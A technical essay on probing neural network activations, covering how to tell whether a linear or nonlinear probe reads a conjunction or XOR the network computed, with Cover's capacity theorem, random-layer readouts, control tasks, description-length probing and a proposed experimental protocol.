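However, the theorem does not make a product of two readouts more principled than a single ReLU neuron. A change of coordinates turns a product into another product, which is why Lee and Kondor prefer products within the degree-2 family, but it also turns ReLU(w·x + b) into another function of the same form. Both kinds of probe fail the theorem's second requirement, because the sum of two products is not usually a single product and the sum of two neurons usually can't be written as one neuron.

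Requiring stability excludes probes that depend on particular coordinates. In a test with 64 dimensions, Lee and Kondor rewrote a full quadratic probe for new coordinates, and its outputs changed by at most about 10⁻¹¹. A probe restricted to the 50 terms that mattered most in the old coordinates failed in the new ones, with an R² of −18.3. Sparse probes, which may use only a few neurons, also depend on the coordinates. This is reasonable for studying those neurons, but not for studying what information the layer holds. The symmetry argument applies only to the final layer. Lee and Kondor point out that the middle layers, where most probing is done, may have different symmetries.

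A probe from a principled family can still do computation that the network hasn't done. Degree-2 polynomials can compute every AND and XOR of two linearly readable features, and degree-n polynomials can compute every conjunction of n. Lee and Kondor embedded two features with values +1 and −1 at random in 64 dimensions and tested whether probes could tell if the features were equal. The quadratic probe was right every time, and the linear probe scored 50.1 percent. A well-placed threshold would have given the linear probe 75 percent, the most it could score on this task, but the usual fitting methods don't find it, because on balanced XOR data the weights that minimize their loss are all zero.

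### More weights than examples

A linear probe can't form products, but with enough weights it can fit labels that have nothing to do with the network. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calculated how many labelings a linear classifier can fit. Take N points in d dimensions and label each one positive or negative. If the points are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, a hyperplane through the origin can separate exactly

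C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

of the 2^N possible labelings. A bias counts as one more weight, so for a probe with a bias, d + 1 takes the place of d. For four points in a plane, the formula then gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labelings. This matches the count for two yes-or-no features, where only XOR and its opposite are out of reach.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Every separable labeling of the first N points allows at least one label for the next point. It allows both if some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, because a slight shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so the number of labelings that allow both is C(N, d−1). Therefore

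C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

and since a single point has two labelings, repeated substitution gives the formula.

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the probability that a linear classifier can fit random labels, which equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. This probability is 1 when N is at most d, and one half when N is 2d. Cover therefore took the capacity of a linear classifier to be two examples per weight. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) states the same limit as two patterns per neuron, and notes that random points are almost certain to be in general position.

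A linear probe trained on 5,120 activations from a language model such as LLaMA-2-13B has 5,121 weights, including the bias. Given 1,000 examples in general position, it can fit all 2^1000 possible labelings. Its training accuracy can therefore be 100 percent whether the labels mark true sentences, XORs or coin tosses, so this accuracy carries no information about the model.

| Training examples | Labelings the probe can fit | New points left undecided |
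|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all | all |
| 10,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10,242 | 50% | 98% |
| 10,500 | 0.6% | 95% |
| 20,480 | practically none | 33% |
| 51,200 | practically none | 11% |

The last column comes from Cover's analysis of generalization. He called a new point ambiguous if some hyperplane that separates the training examples puts it in one class and another such hyperplane puts it in the other. For a randomly chosen separable labeling, the probability that a new point is ambiguous is C(N, d)/C(N, d+1), where d is now the number of activations without the bias. With 1,000 examples, every new point is ambiguous, so the training labels alone don't determine its class. Almost every new point is still ambiguous with twice as many examples as weights.

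Cover explicitly left out two things that help real probes generalize. Examples of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to choose a hyperplane near the middle of the gap between classes. Researchers have to measure accuracy on new examples to find out whether these are enough in a particular case.

The same count applies to any probe that is a weighted sum of fixed functions, as Cover showed for polynomial surfaces. A full quadratic on 5,120 activations has about 13.1 million weights, so it could fit random labels on about 26 million examples in general position. A product of two readouts, plus linear terms, has only about 15,000 weights. Both can compute an AND, but the full quadratic can memorize a far larger dataset.

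### What held-out accuracy repairs

A linear probe can't classify XOR when a network stores only two features, A and B, and its activations are a plain sum of them. The four combinations of A and B then form a parallelogram in a space of any dimension, so extra coordinates don't help. This doesn't conflict with Cover's theorem, which assumes points in general position, because the corners of a parallelogram all lie in one plane. Levin (2026) argues in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* that XOR is impossible for a linear classifier in two dimensions but trivial in two thousand, which is true of four points in general position but not of these four.

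The conflict disappears because real examples differ in more than two features. A thousand sentences about different cities have a thousand different activation vectors, which may well be in general position even if the average vectors of the four combinations form a parallelogram. A probe can then fit the XOR on its training sentences by using whatever is peculiar to each one. New sentences have different peculiarities, so the weights fitted to the old ones produce only noise. Training accuracy can thus be 100 percent while accuracy on new sentences stays at or below 75 percent.

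This makes held-out accuracy a good test for memorization, unless the test examples share details with the training examples, such as a particular word or city. A probe can then reuse what it memorized, and control tasks measure how well it can do this. A probe can also score well by chance if the test set is small. With 200 balanced examples, the accuracy of a probe that guesses has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

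Held-out accuracy can't reveal that a probe is computing the answer from stored parts, because multiplying r_A by r_B is correct for every input. Lee and Kondor's product classifier, for example, scored 0.955 on new pairs of words. The classifier had learned a correct rule that the network had not applied, so better data splits would not have changed the conclusion.

A probe with too many weights can also miss a feature that is present. Suppose that each training activation has a part unique to it, of length 1 and perpendicular to all the others, and that the XOR separates the two classes by a distance s along one further direction. A probe that memorizes N examples needs a weight vector of length √N to return +1 and −1, which is about 32 for 1,000 examples. A probe that reads the XOR's direction needs a vector of length 2/s. A penalty on large weights therefore favors the XOR's direction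 only if s is larger than 2/√N, or about 0.06 for 1,000 examples. If s is smaller, the probe will largely memorize and will do badly on new examples, even though the XOR is readable. A failed probe with few examples is therefore weak evidence that a low-salience feature is absent.

### Readouts over a random layer

The false positives so far have come from a nonlinear probe or from memorization. A linear probe trained on plenty of data avoids both. If it returns the AND with an error well below 1/4, some earlier layer must have added a component that depends on both features, though that layer need not have learned anything about the features.

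Hänni and colleagues prove this for Universal-AND. Their Theorem 3 assumes a layer of ReLU neurons with random Gaussian weights and no biases, and a fixed number k of active features. With high probability, the AND of every pair of features is ε-linearly represented in this layer once its width reaches about 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The layer is untrained, and only the readout weights depend on the pair.

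As in Newgas's trained circuit, the readout for a pair gives positive weights to neurons whose two input weights have the same sign and negative weights to the others, but here the readout weights all have the same size. The table gives the average outputs for three active features and input weights with a standard deviation of 1.

| Active features | Average output where signs agree | Average output where signs differ | Difference divided by 0.337 |
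|---|---|---|---|
| both in the pair, one other | 0.86 | 0.52 | 1 |
| one in the pair, two others | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| neither in the pair, three others | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

As in that circuit, the two groups have the same average output unless both features are present. When both are present, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel, so the total input varies more across neurons in the same-sign group. The ReLU turns this wider spread into a higher average output. Hänni and colleagues took the idea from neurons that square their inputs, where the product of the two weights is a suitable readout weight. For ReLU neurons, the sign of that product is enough.

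The remaining error comes from averaging over a limited number of neurons, d. With three active features it is typically about 7.3/√d, which is 0.23 for 1,000 neurons and 0.07 for 10,000. For a larger number of active features, k, it is about 2.8k/√d, because a neuron's noise grows as √k while the difference between the two groups shrinks as 1/√k. The full version of the theorem gives a smaller error, of order √(k/d), but the estimates in its proof lead to k/√d. This discrepancy doesn't affect Theorem 3, where k is fixed.

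The full version also requires all inputs to have nearly the same length, a condition that Theorem 3 omits. For features that each have their own coordinate, this means the number of active features must stay about the same. The condition matters for the sign-matching readout. If we scale it to return 1 when the pair and one other feature are active, it returns about 1.39 when only the pair is active. Hänni and colleagues can drop the condition by adding two more layers that equalize the lengths.

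The readout does most of the task-specific computing here. The random layer provides many nonlinear functions of random mixtures of features, and the readout combines them to isolate one pair of features. Hänni and colleagues compare this to earlier work on random features, in which a trained weighted sum of random nonlinear functions can approximate a wide range of target functions.

### Newgas's frozen layer

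Newgas observed the same effect in training. He froze the first layer of his toy network at random values and trained only the readout. In the case he plots, with 10,000 neurons, the readout weights formed a pattern similar to the fully trained network's. Training the first layer as well gave it the two-valued weights described earlier but lowered the loss only by a constant factor.

Newgas offers an alternative reading of his results. If sparse features are in superposition along sufficiently random directions, a linear readout can recover any logical function of them, with some error. This works only if the activations first pass through a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, since a plain sum limits the accuracy of an AND readout no matter how random the directions are.

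The readout has far more weights than the first layer, which gives it room to compute. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the first layer has 100 × 1,000 = 10⁵ weights. The readout has 1,000 × 100² = 10⁷, because Newgas gave it an output for every ordered pair. Even the 4,950 outputs needed to represent each pair of different features once have about five million weights. Newgas made the readout this large so that the number of neurons would be the only bottleneck.

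However, these weights are too few for the readout to memorize its answers. Each pair has its own readout, with 1,000 weights and a bias, and by Cover's estimate a classifier of that size can fit random labels for only about 2,000 points. Training covered all 161,700 ways to choose three active features out of 100 many times over. The readout must therefore use a regularity in the random layer's outputs, and its success carries over to new inputs. Accuracy on held-out data thus cannot show whether the layer was random or trained for the task.

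The readout did the largest share of the computing in the networks mentioned earlier that had ten or more active features and whose first-layer weights stayed near their random starting values. The readout had a hundred times as many weights as the first layer, so it could reduce the loss with little change to that layer.

These networks did not necessarily compute conjunctions well. With ten active features and 100 neurons, the sign-matching readout would have a typical error of about 2.8, nearly three times the signal it is meant to detect. A trained readout can do better, but Newgas describes the solutions in this range as degenerate. A random layer supports accurate conjunctions only if few features are active relative to its width.

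### Why Roger's random network gave a different answer

Theorem 3 seems to conflict with Fabien Roger's experiment, in which a probe on a random network could read the XOR of two entries only if the input contained many copies of each.

One difference is sparsity. In Theorem 3 only k features are active, and the rest contribute nothing to any neuron. In Roger's vectors every entry is +1 or −1, so every entry interferes with every readout.

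The network's width also limits how well linear probes can read XORs on average. An input of 1,000 independent entries, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, has 499,500 pairwise XORs, all uncorrelated with one another. The network's output also has 1,000 numbers, because each of Roger's blocks adds its input to its output, which preserves the width. Linear readouts of those numbers, with a bias, form a space of at most 1,001 dimensions. The shares of variance they can explain in all the XORs therefore add up to at most 1,001, or an average of 0.2 percent per XOR. This limit holds for any choice of random weights and any method of training the probe.

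Now suppose the 1,000 numbers are 20 independent entries, each repeated 50 times. Only 190 distinct pairwise XORs remain, and 1,000 outputs are enough in principle to represent all of them. Redundancy helps here because it gives the layer more neurons for each distinct feature.

The count doesn't contradict Theorem 3, in which a layer can support far more ANDs than it has neurons. With three of 100 features active, a particular AND is true for only 98 of the 161,700 possible inputs. A readout that is off by 0.1 on every input still always detects it. But the readout's mean squared error is 0.01, far larger than the feature's variance of about 0.0006, so it explains none of the variance. Detection only requires small absolute errors, which takes far fewer neurons than explaining the variance. For an XOR that is true half the time, the same error of 0.1 would mean explaining 96 percent of the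 variance.

Language models fall between these two settings. For a random layer of 20,000 neurons, the estimate of 2.8k/√d gives an error of about 0.2 with ten equally strong active features and about 2 with a hundred. So the number of features active at once determines whether such a layer would make arbitrary conjunctions readable, and nobody knows that number for a real model.

The signal for a conjunction also depends on how strong its two features are. Copying only those two features c times would multiply the signal by about c, as long as many other features still dominate the noise. A trained network may do something similar by writing a feature to many neurons or by giving it a long representation vector. Doubling the strength of both features would make the signal for their conjunction about four times as large.

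Hänni and colleagues suggest that random mixing could explain the XORs that Marks found. The probe for "Alice XOR not" failed in the shuffled LLaMA, which is evidence against random mixing as a complete explanation. But training may have contributed only indirectly, by making the model carry "Alice" and "not" strongly to the end of the sentence, where its nonlinear layers would mix them without having learned to. One could test this by strengthening both features in the shuffled model to match their strength in the trained one, then probing for their XOR again.

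## Which controls tell a readout from a probe that has learned the task?

To judge a probe's accuracy, we need to know how well the same probe could do without anything the network learned. Researchers have tried to find out by training the probe on meaningless labels, by attaching it to an untrained network, and by counting how many weights or examples it needs.

### Random labels for every word

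In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging. In the real task, the probe receives the activations at one word and chooses among 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely. If "dog" is tagged as an adverb, it counts as an adverb wherever it occurs. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

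Each word keeps the same random tag wherever it occurs, so a probe that memorizes the tags in training can use them on the test sentences, where researchers can measure the memorization. If every occurrence had its own random tag, a probe of any capacity would score at chance on new sentences. The highest possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

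Hewitt and Liang probed the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They trained their probes on 39,832 annotated English sentences. Results are percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
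| one hidden layer, 1,000 neurons, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| one hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the control tags, so the small gain on the real task may come from the larger probe's capacity. The linear probe also memorizes a lot, since its 45 outputs give it about 46,000 weights.

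Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Limiting the rank of the linear probe, so that it computed all 45 scores from 10 weighted sums, had the same effect. Penalizing large weights and training on fewer sentences also worked for part of speech, but training on fewer sentences substantially reduced accuracy on the harder task of predicting which word each word depends on grammatically.

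Dropout, which switches off random inputs and neurons during training, was the most popular way to limit what probes could learn at the time. It helped the linear probe but not the part-of-speech probes with hidden layers. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but here that gap is already small because the memorized tags also work on test sentences.

Selectivity measures memorization, but a probe can also go wrong by combining features itself. The probe with 1,000 hidden neurons often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had marked it singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and then combined them. If so, the probe computed the conjunction. The control task can't detect this. A probe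 that multiplies two linear readouts has too few weights to memorize thousands of words, so it would be highly selective, but it can still compute an XOR that the network never computed.

### Control accuracy depends on the network too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that a probe's score on the control tags depends on the network. The score should be the same for any network if only the probe can learn the tags. They compared two ordinary probes on GPT-2 with a prompting method, which trains 200 vectors placed before the input so that the frozen model itself outputs the tag. They then repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights.

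| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy fell sharply for all three methods when the weights were random. The two kinds of control also give conflicting results for prompting. Its selectivity on the trained model is the lowest of the three, at 19.8 points. But on the random model, its accuracy is barely above the 12.6 percent from always answering with the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least by itself.

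A probe has to recognize a word to memorize its tag, and some activations make this easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's results, for example, the linear probe's control accuracy was 71.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent on its second. Its accuracy on the real tags was also 0.6 points lower on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest this may be because the probe on the first layer gets more help from recognizing individual words, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the second layer represents part of speech less well. Selectivity is therefore a fair way to compare probes that read the same activations, but across layers or models it reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations.

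Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words, because words recur, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Most sentences occur only once in a dataset, so the probe cannot reuse a memorized label.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018) made this comparison for recurrent networks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. Hewitt and Liang report that Zhang and Bowman could tag parts of speech almost as well from untrained networks as from trained ones when the probes had plenty of labeled data. With less data, the trained networks gave clearly better results. Individual words were also easiest to identify from the untrained networks, so memorization probably explains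 much of the high tagging scores there.

The difference between the two scores estimates what training contributed to the readout. A probe may succeed for different reasons on the two networks, so equal scores don't show that training contributed nothing. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 percent on an untrained counterpart. But on the control task, it scored 65.2 percent on ELMo and 75.7 percent on the untrained network. The probe on ELMo had less access to word identity, so it must have relied more on something ELMo had learned.

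The baseline also depends on which weights the researcher randomizes. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomized only the layers that combine words with their context. Li, Cotterell and Sachan randomized all of GPT-2, and the accuracy of a logistic regression probe fell from 89.6 to 38.8 percent. The studies differ in other ways too, but a trained word vector already reflects the word's usual part of speech, so keeping the vectors isolates what the later layers learned. Randomizing all the weights instead measures the effect of all the training.

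### Counting bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with description length, which also measures the effort needed to reach that accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label yᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), sending that label takes −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits. This is 1 bit at a probability of one half and about 0.014 bits at 0.99. The receiver also needs the probe, so the description length includes the bits needed to convey it.

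Voita and Titov count this cost in two ways. In the online code, the sender transmits a small first block of t₁ labels without any probe, which costs t₁ log₂ K bits for K classes. Both sides then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, retrain on the larger set, and continue. The total is

t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all later labels, and each probability comes from the probe trained on the blocks before it. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and the training set then roughly doubled at each step. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code.

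The variational code explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a probability distribution α over possible weights, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The total code length is KL(β‖α), which measures how far β departs from α, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the labels using weights drawn from β. A probe with many precisely tuned weights therefore has a long code.

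Voita and Titov applied both codes to ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives the online code's length in thousands of bits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control tags | Code, real tags | Code, control tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| first layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, because a word's vector and random tag are the same in every context, whereas its real tag can change. But the code for the random tags is 75 percent longer, because the probe has to learn each word separately. On the first layer, the real tags take about 0.1 bits per word and the random tags about 0.54.

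The variational method also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. On the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a suitable probe size by hand.

Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In a second set of part-of-speech experiments, accuracy was 97.8 percent for the first layer of ELMo and 95.7 percent for an untrained counterpart, but the code for the untrained network was 53 percent longer. The variational and online codes can rank the networks differently, though. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on the second layer was slightly shorter for the untrained network, while the online code was shorter for the trained one.

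A short code shows that a given type of probe can capture the labels with a simple rule, but not that the network applied the rule. If a network stores A and B as a plain sum, a probe with one product term needs few examples to learn their XOR, so its code is short even though the probe does the combining. A linear probe's code is informative here because, on balanced data, the best linear probe gives every XOR label a probability of one half, so encoding 10,000 labels takes at least about 10,000 bits.

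### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the premise that a probe should be weak. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits that the activations R provide about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The entropy H(T) is the average uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's average cost per label, H_q(T | R), can't be lower than H(T | R) except by chance on a finite sample, so

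I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the most accurate estimate. Limiting a probe's capacity can only make the estimate worse. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity as a standard. A lookup table that returns the tag it saw in training, or the most common tag for a new word, is an ideal solution to the control task. Selecting for selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorization is part of knowing a language. They also draw the opposite conclusion from the "Systems" example. They consider the larger probe the better guide to what the activations contain because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

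But we can't learn what a network has done from mutual information alone. Pimentel and colleagues assume that different sentences always produce different activations, which is very likely when the activations are real numbers. An unrestricted decoder could then recover the sentence from the activations and work out the property from there, so the activations of the whole sentence contain exactly as much information about the property as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about the language and not about the network.

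To get a more useful quantity, they define the gain over a control function c, which discards part of the activations' information:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues' control functions keep only the word's identity, which they represent with a static vector. The gain is the extra information that a model's activations carry about the label, so it measures how much the context adds. English part-of-speech labels had an entropy of 3.61 bits. A probe on the language model BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and one on static vectors left 0.39, so the estimated gain was 0.16 bits. The estimate was positive in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A true gain can't be negative, because discarding the context can't add information. The negative estimates arose because the probes learned less well from BERT's activations than from the static vectors. The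 estimated gain therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can learn from the activations, even when a researcher wants to measure only information. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that future work define this ease of extraction rigorously.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) argue in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that randomizing the labels, as Hewitt and Liang do, is an equivalent control to randomizing the representations. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether to limit the probe.

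Limiting the probe's power makes sense when the question is whether a network has combined two features. Suppose A and B are independent and each is present half the time, so their XOR has an entropy of 1 bit. A network that stores A and B as a plain sum and one that also has a separate direction for the XOR both contain that full bit. A sufficiently strong probe gives the same result for both networks, but a linear probe finds no information about the XOR in the first and the full bit in the second.

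### Controls in recent studies

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends that every probing study report a control task, use the simplest adequate probe, and repeat its results across random seeds and data splits. It also suggests an untrained-network baseline and description length for judging complex probes. The survey describes a control task only as random labels for the inputs. It doesn't require a recurring item to keep the same label, and without that requirement the control can be much less informative.

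Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They tested whether probes could predict how much of a task remains, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, using the activations of π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They trained probes with no hidden layer and with hidden layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons, both on the true values and on values shuffled across all moments of all recordings. They set aside complete recordings for testing, so neighboring moments couldn't end up in both the training and test sets. The gap in performance between true and shuffled values was large at every width.

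On the reserved recordings, however, a large gap is almost guaranteed. No probe can predict a shuffled value in a new recording, so a probe does best by always answering 0.5, which gives an average error of about 0.25. Any probe that reads progress at all beats this, whatever its capacity. Shuffled labels are more useful on the training data, where they show how much each probe can memorize. Bhardwaj and colleagues recorded both errors.

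They also trained a linear probe on the robot's raw observations to check whether the model had made progress easier to read. With 50 training recordings of one task, the probe on the activations reached an R² of 0.81 on new recordings. The probe on the observations had an R² of about −2,628 because its predictions fell far outside the possible range. This supports the claim that the model makes progress easier to read, but it doesn't show that the observations lack the information, since the model computes its activations from them.

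Neither control showed which part of the input the probe relied on. When Bhardwaj and colleagues named a different object in the instruction, the output of their most accurate probe hardly changed. The probe apparently estimated progress from the images, regardless of which task the robot was supposed to do.

A probe can also succeed because the two classes differ in some irrelevant way. This is a serious problem in detecting benchmark contamination, which means testing whether a model saw particular test questions during training. A probe trained to separate suspect questions from unseen ones may pick up differences in topic, date or length. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore trains the same kind of probe on features that require no memory of the questions, including averaged word vectors, short strings of characters, text length, and probabilities from another model that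 has not seen the questions. Excess separability is the activation probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of this baseline. Further checks include matching text lengths, using random labels, and splitting the unseen questions into two halves that the probe should not be able to tell apart.

Braun found that subtracting the baseline probe's accuracy can create false positives. The simulations had 200 suspect questions, 96-dimensional activations and no contamination. With 96 baseline features, the baseline probe was 65 percent accurate, and a test based on the largest excess over the baseline at any layer gave a false alarm 3 percent of the time. With 1,200 baseline features, the baseline's accuracy fell to 57 percent, because a probe needs more examples to find a good direction among more features, and the false alarm rate rose to 99 percent. A baseline probe should therefore have roughly the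 same chance of success as the probe it checks.

Braun's revised test compares accuracies across layers, so that the baseline cancels out, and corrects for surface differences that vary with depth. On real models, accounting for the uncertainty in this correction raised the one apparently significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Control scores are estimates and need error bars, like probe scores.

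### A protocol for a conjunction probe

Random labels are a weak control for a conjunction. Two yes-or-no features, A and B, have four combinations, and there are only 16 ways to label those combinations yes or no. Hewitt and Liang's method, applied to combinations instead of words, picks one of these 16 labelings at random. If the network stores A and B as a plain sum, a linear probe can fit every labeling except XOR and its opposite without memorizing anything.

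With balanced data, the best linear probe on a plain sum averages 96.9 percent over the 16 labelings, so selectivity is 3.1 points for AND and −21.9 points for XOR. If the network makes every combination readable, all 16 labelings reach 100 percent and selectivity is zero for both. AND therefore has higher selectivity in a network that never combined the features than in one that makes every combination readable.

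Shuffling the labels across individual sentences only tests whether the label has any relation to the activations. AND is related to both of its parts, so a probe can pass this test even if the network doesn't represent the conjunction. A useful control has to rule out the particular ways this can happen. The pair that Marks tested, "the speaker is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'", can serve as an example.

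1. **Hold out words.** Put all statements about a given city on the same side of the split, including the negated ones, and use equal numbers of the four combinations. Choose the layer and the penalty on a third set of cities. A probe then gains nothing by memorizing cities, so random labels per city would add no information.

2. **Find the best score from the parts.** Train one linear probe for each feature, and give only their two scores to a final classifier of the same type as the conjunction probe. For XOR, the result should be at most about 75 percent with a linear classifier, but it can reach 100 percent with one that multiplies or has a hidden layer.

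3. **Use an untrained network of equal width.** Keep the architecture, the number of examples and the probe the same, and repeat with several sets of random weights. The two features should also be equally strong in both networks, since width and feature strength both affect how readable a random layer makes their conjunction.

4. **Vary the capacity.** Repeat the comparisons with different numbers of training examples, different penalties, and probes ranging from linear ones to ones with a wide hidden layer. Growing training sets also provide the online code at no extra cost.

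For AND, accuracy is useless in the second step because a probe can reach 100 percent using the parts alone. The researcher should instead fit a linear readout to the values 0 and 1, average its output on the test statements for each combination, and compute f(11) − f(10) − f(01) + f(00). As before, this is 0 on average for a plain sum if the combinations don't differ in other features. For a perfect readout of AND, it is 1. With 200 independent test statements per combination and a standard deviation of 0.3 within each, the standard error is 0.3 × √(4/200), or about 0.04. A result of 0.2 would be clear evidence against a plain sum, even though the readout of AND is poor.

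A separate check looks for accidental differences between the statements by training a linear probe on the sum of each statement's input word vectors. Because each word adds the same vector whatever the other words are, the sum can't contain a conjunction of two words. If the probe scores well above 75 percent on XOR for new cities, something else in the wording correlates with the answer.

For XOR on new cities, with balanced combinations and plenty of training data, the possible results are:

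| Source of a successful readout | Linear probe | Linear probe, untrained network | Probe with one product |
|---|---|---|---|
| the probe combines two stored features | at most 75% | no need to test | near 100% |
| random mixing in the layers | above 75% | about as high | near 100% |
| something the network learned | above 75% | clearly lower | near 100% |

The last column is the same in every row, so the most accurate probe is the least informative here. Even the bottom row doesn't show whether the network uses the XOR, which only an intervention on its activations can test.

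Marks's experiment met part of this standard, since his linear probe for "Alice XOR not" succeeded on the trained network and failed on a shuffled one of the same width. It mainly lacked the capacity sweep. The probe had only about 2,400 training examples, so it may have failed just because the XOR was harder to find in the shuffled network. Templates of this kind can produce far more statements. If the probe's accuracy on the shuffled network stayed below 75 percent with 50,000 of them, that would be much better evidence that training the network was necessary.

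## Does a successful probe show that the network uses what it reads?

Good controls can show that a readout depends on something the network learned. They don't show that the rest of the network does anything with it. People often take one accurate probe as support for four different claims:

1. The activations contain information about the feature.
2. A linear probe can read the feature from them.
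3. The network computes the feature for a purpose, because doing so improved its performance in training.
4. Later layers use the feature, so their output would change if the feature changed and everything else stayed the same.

If a probe has high accuracy on new inputs, the information is present and linearly readable, but the network may not use it, and it may not be there for a purpose. We can see why in a network with only three hidden neurons.

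### A readable conjunction that the network doesn't use

Let a be 1 if feature A is present and 0 otherwise, and let b be the same for feature B. The hidden neurons compute n₁ = ReLU(a + b), n₂ = ReLU(a − b) and n₃ = ReLU(b − a). The network's output is (n₁ + n₂ − n₃)/2.

| A | B | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Network's output | Probe for AND: (n₁ − n₂ − n₃)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
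| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network's output always equals A, and all three neurons contribute to it. A linear probe on the same neurons reads A AND B without error. But when A is present, adding B changes A AND B from 0 to 1 and leaves the output at 1. The probe can read the conjunction only because the neurons combine their inputs with different signs, which neurons with random weights also do.

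Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. They therefore warn that probes may detect concepts that no later computation uses, perhaps including the XORs Marks found. Even if a direction explains 80 percent of the variance, they think this may not be strong evidence that the network uses it. They also warn that the network may not use some of the features found by sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of them active at a time.

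Trained networks contain readable features that their training task didn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To make verb tense useless for this task, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. They also trained the same types of network on equally large samples of mixed tense. In one type of network, a probe for tense scored 82.8 percent after past-tense training and 82.9 percent after mixed training. Guessing would score 50 percent.

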